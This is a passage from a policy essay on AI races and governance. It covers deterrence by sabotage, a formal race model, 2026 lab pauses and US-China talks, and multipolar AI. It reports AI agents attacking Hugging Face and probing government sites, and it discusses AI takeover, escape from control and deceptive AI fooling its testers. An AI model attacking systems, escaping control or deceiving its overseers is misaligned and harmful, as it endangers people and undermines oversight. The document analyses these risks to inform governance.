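Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections, a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals enough time. They add that deterrence often works without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never defined "sufficiently", and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft and drones near NATO's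 borders. Nobody has published exactly what would lead NATO to shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it were sure of going unpunished. When verbal warnings don't make the limit clear, a small act of sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far.

These examples are less useful than they seem because both sides can see a blackout or an incursion, while the share of research that AI does inside a foreign laboratory rises smoothly and out of sight. A government will also find it hard to keep its own companies from crossing the line if it cannot tell whether they are near it.

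### Attacks by mistake

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, argues that states would find it much harder to observe one another's progress than the deterrence proposal assumes. An intelligence agency might miss a dangerous project or mistake a harmless one for a bid to dominate the world. Arnold also worries that a sudden advance could take rivals by surprise.

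Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND had already warned that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The alert channel that Washington announced with Beijing in September 2026 might help either government ask about a suspicious event before acting on it, though the government asking might not believe the answer.

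Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could lead to premature attacks. They argue that racing to build superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that their escalation ladder, which starts with small steps, would reduce it. That is a fair reply to anyone who would leave the race unregulated. But they also want international norms to become more accepting of attacks on AI projects. If governments come to see such attacks as legitimate self-defence, they will probably attack on weaker evidence and launch some mistaken attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

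Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, place AI in an arms control "dead zone", because its military and civilian uses are so closely mixed that inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems visibly different, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks that others could verify. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from rich markets. This could prevent an attack on a hospital's data centre mistaken for a weapons laboratory. It would not help much with a recursion, since the system that automates AI research is likely to be commercial.

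### Whether sabotage would stop a project or only delay it

A government can deter a rival by convincing it that its attempt will fail (denial) or that retaliation would outweigh the gains from success (punishment). Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states threaten to sabotage each other's projects, begins as a form of denial, but critics doubt that sabotage can hold a rival back enough.

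*Refining MAIM* argues that developers watch their training runs closely, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. Much computing power is also spread across many sites and owners. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. Mazarr is more pessimistic about open attack, and thinks neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

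Hendrycks and Khoja make a good case that frontier training is concentrated today and that protecting it would take a lot of time and effort. Both sides could be right at different times, since sabotage may be quite effective against a handful of huge sites now and much less so once governments have had time to prepare. The threat of sabotage would then weaken as superintelligence got closer, when it was most needed.

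If sabotage only delays a rival's project, a state would have to add punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which carry a much higher risk of war. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND also pointed out that the threat of sabotage gives a government little reason to abandon its project. Unless the attack does some additional harm, the government does at least as well by continuing, because it then loses the project only if the sabotage works.

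Hendrycks and Khoja answer this objection by claiming less than in the original proposal. They say that MAIM can be useful even if a state races regardless. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave less for research. Rivals could aim their threats at the riskiest methods, above all recursion, and so steer it towards safer ones. If it fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, it would reveal its intentions. These are real benefits, but they only slow and shape a race, whereas MAIM was meant to deter every state from bidding for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja still expect that, faced with such a determined response, no state would pursue dominance whatever the consequences.

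MIRI's essay recommends drawing the line much earlier, at something other states can see, such as the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Scher and colleagues later built their draft treaty around limits of this kind. Chips and data centres are easier to count than capabilities are to measure, so this answers the complaint that the lines are unclear. But it gives up the idea that states could keep developing AI while deterring each other with threats. Deterrence would instead be used to enforce a halt, and governments would have to want the halt first.

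### One estimate of the odds

Delaney breaks the forecast into three steps and gives a probability for each, assuming the earlier ones hold. For simplicity, he treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur.

| Step | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| China then takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
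| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying them gives about 25% for the whole forecast. His numbers also imply, though he does not say so, a 42% chance that China acts (0.7 × 0.6). In two-fifths of those cases the United States does not back down, which gives that outcome a probability of about 17%, making it about two-thirds as likely as the threat working. Some of these cases would be mild, with American companies carrying on in better-protected sites, but they would probably also include any war that MAIM caused.

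The figures are one analyst's judgement, and he gives reasons to doubt each of them. China may not foresee the danger, since many influential people there doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. It might expect to catch up quickly by copying or stealing American models, and so have no need to attack. Or Washington might dismiss its warnings, because China has issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on.

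Delaney also shows that the practical advice depends sharply on whether one wants MAIM to work. Someone who does should prefer data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and without the highest level of cybersecurity. Someone who would rather see the United States race ahead should want them hardened and dispersed, with a public commitment to severe retaliation. But security weak enough to let a foreign government watch a project may also let a criminal group steal from it.

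### Resilience as an alternative

Mazarr's own proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, reverses much of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence about foreign AI and keep investing enough not to fall far behind. Most importantly, it would make its society and its AI industry harder to damage by dispersing, concealing and defending data centres and by protecting critical infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a related case for resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster during the race, whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

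Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Even brilliant discoveries would take years to test and manufacture. On this view, there would be no single moment when one country could subdue the rest, and the more likely dangers are separate incidents, such as an engineered pathogen or a system that escapes control, which sabotage between governments does little to address.

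Mazarr would expect a fortified data centre to absorb shocks and make a first strike pointless, while Hendrycks and Khoja would take it as a sign that its owner is preparing to break out. Which view is right depends largely on how fast AI progresses. If power shifts by a few percent a year, rivals can adjust their bargains as they go, and fortifications mainly prevent rash attacks. If it could shift by half in a few months, fortifications would protect a state while it made itself dominant, so its rivals might attack before it finished building them.

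Mazarr's promise of restraint has the same weakness as any promise in the two-period example. He admits there is too little trust for promises to solve the problem alone. Still, unlike MAIM, resilience would mostly be worth having even if the forecasts about superintelligence were wrong.

### Forty-three simulated races

No state has yet faced the situation MAIM describes, so some of the evidence comes from games. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about a race to build radically transformative AI. The sessions ran from September 2020 to July 2024 and took almost 200 hours in total.

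In the standard design, players form four teams, two representing states and two representing multinational technology companies. On each turn, every team secretly chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and decides how to spend its research effort. The facilitator then resolves all the choices at once. A fixed "technology tree" sets out which discoveries lead to which others. Teams also have a budget and three kinds of power (soft, hard and cyber), which influence whether their actions succeed.

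In the 2024 preprint of the study, Gruetzemacher and colleagues list twelve recurring patterns, several of which bear on MAIM. Companies usually sided with their own governments, and races often ended with the losing bloc using military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Espionage was widespread, and the theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events in the games. Teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, so several powers remained. Disruptions to the chip supply caused instability and slowed progress but did not stop it.

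Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate. Coordination was difficult even after they had agreed to slow down, because deception was common. The facilitators came to think that the best results often depended on an agreement that guaranteed each state's autonomy, whatever its political system. The commitment problem makes such a guarantee hard to believe. Over the four years, the facilitators also became considerably more afraid of a direct military conflict over AI.

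*Refining MAIM* describes something similar in two other exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. The essay reports no game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even strikes on physical targets halted AI development, though it acknowledges that the sample is limited.

Taken at face value, the games support half of the forecast. Players who were about to lose did attack, as the preventive-war calculation predicts. But MAIM is meant to deter racing, and the prospect of attack did not stop their opponents from racing.

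There are good reasons not to take these findings at face value. They come from what three senior facilitators recalled in interviews with a specialist in the method, rather than from a count of what happened in each session, so "often" could mean a third of the games or nearly all of them. The facilitators also co-wrote the study and helped design the exercise, which is partly meant to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI. The rules assume that AI will advance quickly along a known path, so the games cannot test that assumption.

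The players are also an unreliable guide to how real leaders would act. Someone who orders a strike in a seminar room risks nothing and has a few hours to reach an interesting ending, while a real president would face generals, allies, voters and possible nuclear retaliation. The facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties, so there is little reason to trust anyone's portrayal of the Chinese leadership.

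Games like these are better at revealing what people might try than at measuring how likely they are to try it. So many groups came up with the same kind of attack that governments have reason to plan for it. To estimate whether threats of sabotage deter racing, researchers would need a different design, in which many groups played the same scenario, half of them under a clear and credible threat, and an outsider counted how many in each half still raced.

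## What laboratories, Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

In 2026 the leading AI companies, and then the American and Chinese governments, tried to restrain the AI race without any authority above them. How far they got is the best evidence so far on whether a multipolar world can govern AI by agreement. A simple theory explains the pressure they were under and helps identify which of their steps mattered.

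### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Precautions therefore slow a team down, but if μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race and taking fewer precautions gains a team little.

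A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *es* to it, so the expected gain is ε*es*/μ. The cost is an extra danger of ε in the 1/*n* of cases that it would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

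*s* = μ / (*en*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lower *s*. The table applies the paper's formulas to the case μ = 1, in which skill and risk-taking matter about equally, and gives the chance of a disaster.

| What teams know about capability | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
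| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities can make the race more dangerous, a result that Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its gap to second place divided by the enmity between teams, *e*. If a bitter enemy is only 0.1 behind, the leader takes a tenth of the full precautions and causes a disaster nine times out of ten. Between bitter enemies, public knowledge is at least as dangerous as private knowledge, but at lower enmity it can be safer, as the table shows.

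Extra teams also raise the chance of a disaster in most cases. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of a disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

The dangerous knowledge in this model is about how capable rivals are, and the teams in it cannot make deals, so it does not rule out the inspections that nearly every plan for AI relies on. Inspectors would check a rival's precautions, and what they learn might let the teams agree to stop cutting them. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can hinder trust, and they recommend building trust, merging teams and agreeing on common aims. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which presents a later model, finds that information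 about rivals can raise or lower risk, since states that discover a wide gap between them compete less. It also finds that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely, which is how many people describe the race to superintelligence.

Nobody can measure μ or *e* for real laboratories, so the percentages are not forecasts, but the model can be used to sort policies. A policy helps if it reduces the number of racers, makes them less hostile to one another, or lets them keep to a level of safety that none would choose alone.

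### An experiment with 338 people

There is little evidence about how people behave in such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

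The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players were no more careful with a ceiling of 90% than with one of 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. When the researchers explored the data afterwards, they found that players were substantially more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks than players in the lead, although that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

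These later findings need a new experiment to confirm them. The game also differs from an AI race because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Still, the findings fit the worry in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. If people respond more to what their opponent just did than to the size of the danger, warnings alone will not slow a race much, and a visible act of restraint might do more.

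### Companies that paused alone

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its standing pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version of its safety policy, the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The leading team in the race model does much the same when everyone's capability is public, taking precautions if its lead is large and forgoing them if a rival is close behind.

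Yet both leading companies paused some work that summer. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some riskier kinds of training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In late September, OpenAI also paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026).

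In December 2025 the software engineer Ali Dasdan wrote that voluntary pauses in AI "fail to materialize" (Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*). Companies soon did pause voluntarily, even though they lost time in a close race. But they did so after finding specific failures in their own systems or tests, and most of the pauses lasted only weeks. A plan for superintelligence has to deal with predicted dangers, and stopping for one of those is a much bigger step than stopping to repair a fault already seen. Each pause was also unilateral, so no competitor had to stop at the same time, and each company could resume whenever it chose.

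### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) took its name from *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published in July. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was his fear that within six to twelve months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over computers across the internet.

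He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks people can learn a great deal from today's models, so an extra year or two would be valuable. He would let training continue, but he wants companies to take long enough over each model to make it safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have.

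The three steps Amodei proposed differ mainly in how many others have to agree. A company can take the first alone, by giving outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have. Anthropic immediately committed to this. The second requires companies throughout the democratic world to accept common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei says some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government help, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The third requires democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones and find ways to verify compliance.

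The least demanding step received the warmest replies. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and also promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the call, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would protect people from misuse of a released model, but it would do nothing about a race inside the laboratories, where AI systems already help with the research. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that no industry-wide slowdown was necessary, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). Two months later, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the proposal for mutual sabotage, published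 an essay warning that people might not keep control of a superintelligence far more capable than themselves.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, objects to who is making the argument. He accepts that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A common speed limit would suit whichever company was in front when it began. This is a good reason for somebody other than Anthropic to set the limit, though it doesn't show that the limit would be a mistake. Amodei now takes much the same position, saying that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves as a complete solution.

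### What anyone can enforce

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). In terms of the race model, this was progress because the main American competitors accepted the same precautions together. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that fell behind could abandon it and suffer only embarrassment.

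The first test of the evaluators' access had mixed results. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with them. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* welcomed the commitment but argued that the laboratories were not granting the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Secrecy about uranium plants obstructed atomic inspection in 1946, and commercial secrecy is now obstructing AI evaluation in a similar way, though on a much smaller scale. These companies and evaluators are in the same country and mostly wish each other well, so inspectors from a rival power should expect to see much less.

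In his November essay, Amodei asks for laws and outlines five parts: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent AI from improving itself with no people involved, and a general pacing of frontier AI development. The speed limits go furthest, since they would restrict what a company does inside its own laboratory before it sells anything. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Liability already gives courts some power over developers, but only after the harm, which is too late for the worst accidents.

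Some legal duties exist too, but a company can meet them without changing much. Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps a separate policy. He doubts that a developer would find it hard to evade a legal requirement for risk reports. An auditor with the power to reject a report would help, as would a penalty large enough to matter to a company with billions in revenue.

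Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", chiefly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi asks how the company would find this out, and whether Amodei would support a pause that included everybody. If Amodei would oppose even that pause, no treaty could satisfy him. If he would support it, his objection is that nobody can hold all sides to a pause, which is the usual argument for a higher authority.

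### How much time one country can buy

The companies at the frontier are American, so the United States could slow them all by law without China's agreement or any global body. In the race model, the leader takes its greatest risks when the nearest rival is close. The leading companies are weeks apart, while Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on Epoch AI's index. Much of the pressure to cut corners therefore comes from competition among American companies.

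The American lead does limit how far such a law could go. Suppose that Chinese developers keep following the path that American ones would have taken, *L* months behind, while the Americans slow to a fraction *r* of their normal speed. China then draws level after

*L* / (1 − *r*)

months. With a seven-month lead and half the normal speed, this takes 14 months, by which time the Americans are seven months behind their original schedule. At three-quarters of the normal speed it takes 28 months, and they are again seven months behind. However gently they slow, the delay they have gained when China catches up equals the lead they started with. Amodei hopes for a year or two. Epoch AI's estimates of the gap range from four to 14 months, so only the top of that range would give him even one year.

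The calculation is probably too pessimistic, because Chinese developers who learn from American models would slow down as well. Zvi also thinks the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei suggests. But to gain two years, Washington would almost certainly need China to slow down too, whether by agreement or for lack of chips. Amodei recommends seeking coordination on safety while keeping the export controls that deny China the best chips.

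Both governments treated a pause as helping the other side. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposed slowdown as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The proposal's author says plainly that he wants to preserve the American lead, so the complaint is more than propaganda. Trump refused the slowdown for the opposite reason, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

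*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, suggests when this attitude is most dangerous. If two competitors are only moderately hostile, or the trailing one is not very capable, the trailing one uses a risky technology only if it catches up. An American slowdown that let China catch up could therefore make China less cautious, unless the two governments had agreed on rules by then.

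### A dialogue and a telephone line

Washington and Beijing took a first step in September. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a US-China dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

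A channel of this kind lowers the risk of an attack by mistake. Governments can also use it without giving up any models, chips or secrets, which is probably why it came first. But because it requires no such concessions, it does little to slow the race. A government can report every accident promptly and keep developing AI at full speed.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation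 and competition* (2026).

Sharing test methods could matter more than the telephone line. If American and Chinese engineers measured dangerous abilities in the same way, their governments would have some of the shared terms they need to define a limit. The race model suggests that methods are safer to share than results, because results that showed each side exactly how close the other was could make both less cautious.

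### Shenzhen

Leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) met in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Trump told them that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He then said that the United States opposed and would not allow "any form of globalist regulation" or anything that would control or stifle the technology. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* gives the remarks at length.

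Xi asked the same meeting to deepen cooperation on AI but gave no details. Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper, reported that he had said that summer that the technology should be "always under human control" and had called for more laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In their private talks on 19 November, he told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

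Canada made the sharpest call for international rules. Prime Minister Mark Carney said that the lack of global governance of AI posed an "enormous risk" and that it was "past time" to develop international frameworks. Canada has good reason to want them because, as a middle power without a leading AI company, it would give up little by accepting common limits and would bear many of the consequences if the great powers accepted none. Because Canada has little to give up, its support matters less than a smaller concession from Washington or Beijing would.

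The next day, back in the United States, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding about weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying both that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being. The first rule would seem to forbid a drone from choosing its own targets, whereas the second would allow it once a general had approved the attack.

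VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He warned that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A person would then still be involved in the decision but have almost no influence over it.

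Even a precise version would be hard to check from outside, since a missile looks the same whether an officer or a program ordered its launch. Each side might keep the rule anyway, because no leader wants to lose control of a war to a machine. A rule that both sides would follow out of self-interest needs little enforcement. That makes it a good first agreement, but weak evidence about whether they would keep harder rules. It also restricts only how armies use AI, so companies remain free to build systems as capable as they like.

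Trump's announcement on 20 November could reach further. He told reporters that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi were going to set up "joint guardrails". This was a real change, since he had said in September that he was reluctant to add any. But he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) judged that the trip had mostly produced agreements to keep talking rather than concrete changes.

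Trump's two statements, made a day apart, can be reconciled. He described the guardrails as something for "the two of us", which fits a man who rejects rules made by an international body but will bargain with another strong leader. On that reading, Washington might accept limits that it negotiated itself and could abandon later, but it would refuse the same limits from an authority that could overrule it.

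### Agreements among friends and controls on rivals

That autumn, governments aimed their most forceful measures at their competitors. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that the best chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, which he called second-tier, and that China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own. The US limits do not depend on Beijing's cooperation, because American officials can refuse a licence and punish a company that sells without one.

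A day earlier, the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technology, critical infrastructure and supply chains. The partners in this group, called Pax Silica, were Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Australia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to Asianet Newsable. Unlike the understanding on military AI, the declaration is a written commitment among several governments. But it covers secure supply and, as reported, does not limit what the signatories may build.

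The list partly resembles the democratic coalition that Forethought proposed. Five of Forethought's nine founders signed: the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Canada, New Zealand, Germany and the Netherlands did not, and the Dutch absence matters most because the chip supply chain depends on ASML. The partners also have no vote on American AI. Forethought wanted half of the joint project's computers to be outside the United States, but Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad.

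Export controls and a secure supply chain could still help a multipolar world stay stable for a while. They lengthen the American lead, and in the race model a longer lead lets the front-runner take more care. But they may also raise enmity, which reduces that care. When capabilities are publicly known, the leader's safety level in the model is its lead divided by enmity, *e*, so if controls doubled both, the leader would be no safer. Whether the controls have been justified depends on whether the lead or enmity has grown faster, which nobody has measured.

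### How far the two governments are from a common rule

Neither great power is close to accepting an authority above itself. The American government rejects one in principle. China sounds more favourable and would gain from rules that restrained American companies, but Xi's calls for monitoring and emergency response do not commit him to letting foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre. No one can tell how much Beijing would accept, because Washington has not made an offer that would test it. American politics could change. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, but an American law imposing them would bind only one country.

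A stable multipolar world would need the main powers to agree on what is forbidden, to see whether others comply, and to have a response ready if they don't, but it would not need a global authority. By late November 2026 the United States and China had a way to talk about accidents and a plan to compare tests. They had reached only one of the early stages in MIRI's gradual route to a treaty, the secure channel between officials. Neither government had announced the other early stages, such as tracking its own chips or giving notice of large training runs.

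Dasdan argues that the gap will be very hard to close. He compares AI with past arms control on eight dimensions, including how well inspectors can verify compliance and how easily military uses can be separated from civilian ones, and finds AI harder on all of them. His main recent example is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks about such weapons. The comparison with arms control is useful, but Ukraine is weaker evidence than he suggests, because countries already at war have far less reason to hold back than two that trade with each other. His paper is also preliminary, and its claim that governing transformative AI is orders of magnitude harder than governing nuclear weapons depends on how he scored each dimension.

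Timing is the better reason for doubt. In September, Amodei thought a catastrophic swarm of agents might be six to twelve months away, but the two governments took from September to November to move from a telephone line to an undefined promise of guardrails. They could move faster after a serious accident, as OpenAI did. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A published text for the guardrails, with even one limit that the other side could check, would be a larger step than any the two governments had taken in the year before.

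## A world of many AIs of comparable power

Other AIs, as well as governments, might be able to check a dangerous AI. If many AI systems of roughly equal power worked for many different people and institutions, each might stop the others from taking control. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on emerging technologies, supports this idea in a post called *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. It argues only that people have thought too little about a world of many AIs, not that such a world would be safer or more likely than a world with one.

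The post lists dangers on both sides. With many AIs, more groups could obtain the means for a devastating biological or cyber attack, and any of the AIs might attempt a takeover at any time. With one organisation controlling AI, the struggle to lead it would favour ruthless people. That organisation would probably also test its systems less thoroughly than a whole industry would, so a deceptive AI would have a better chance of fooling it. The post lists more dangers for a single organisation, but describes the two sets as hard to weigh against each other. The comparison depends heavily on whether a world of many AIs could be made less dangerous, and the post suggests several mechanisms for this.

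### Many services instead of one agent

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could take the form of "comprehensive AI services". Each service would do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a chip, with a fixed amount of time and resources. Creating a new service is also a task, so services could automate AI research. Together they could do whatever a superintelligence could do, without any single system pursuing its own goals.

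There are economic reasons to expect something like this. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out that the most advanced model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. To produce a financial report, one agent might ask a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them. Together, the agents could do something that none of them could do alone.

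For Tomašev and colleagues, this is also a reason to worry. They define AGI as a system that can do any task humans routinely do, and they argue that a network of lesser agents, which they call "patchwork AGI", might reach that level before any single model does. Developers might not notice at first, because each agent would still fail a test of general ability. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a paper on economies of AI agents, similarly warns that checking agents one by one leaves the system as a whole unchecked. Drexler's design is meant to avoid building a single powerful agent, but a collection of services could still come to act like one.

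### Software that limits the damage

Another of Foresight's proposals is the principle of least authority, which comes from computer security. It gives each part of a system only the access it needs for its job. For example, a program that displays photographs can open the photographs but not the email. An attacker who takes over one part then gains only that part's access.

The post's example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access. A program on seL4 can use a region of memory only with explicit permission. Researchers have also used formal verification, a form of mathematical proof, to show that the kernel keeps its parts separate. The proof covers every case within its assumptions, while testing covers only the attacks somebody tried. Autonomous systems protected by seL4 withstood a hacking challenge run by DARPA, the American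 military research agency.

Those assumptions leave gaps, because a proof about the kernel does not cover faulty hardware, a stolen password or an administrator who grants too much access. Nor can anyone yet define good behaviour by a large AI model precisely enough to prove it. Formal verification can therefore strengthen the barriers around an AI, but it cannot show that the AI itself is safe. Foresight also suggests encrypting a model so that a person with the key decides which of its answers to unlock, though it concedes that the method is not ready for large systems.

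### Agents that bargain, and programs that read each other

Foresight also hopes that AI will help people reach agreements without a central broker. Many deals fail because finding a partner, negotiating terms or enforcing the result takes too much time or money. A personal AI that acted as a fiduciary, with a duty to serve its owner's interests, could search constantly for partners and negotiate with their AIs, which would make the first two steps easier. Enforcement is harder, since an AI that detects a broken promise cannot penalize whoever broke it.

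The post's answer draws on work by Andrew Critch and others on programs that can read each other's code. In a standard puzzle that shows how this could help, two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player gets 1 more point by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1 each.

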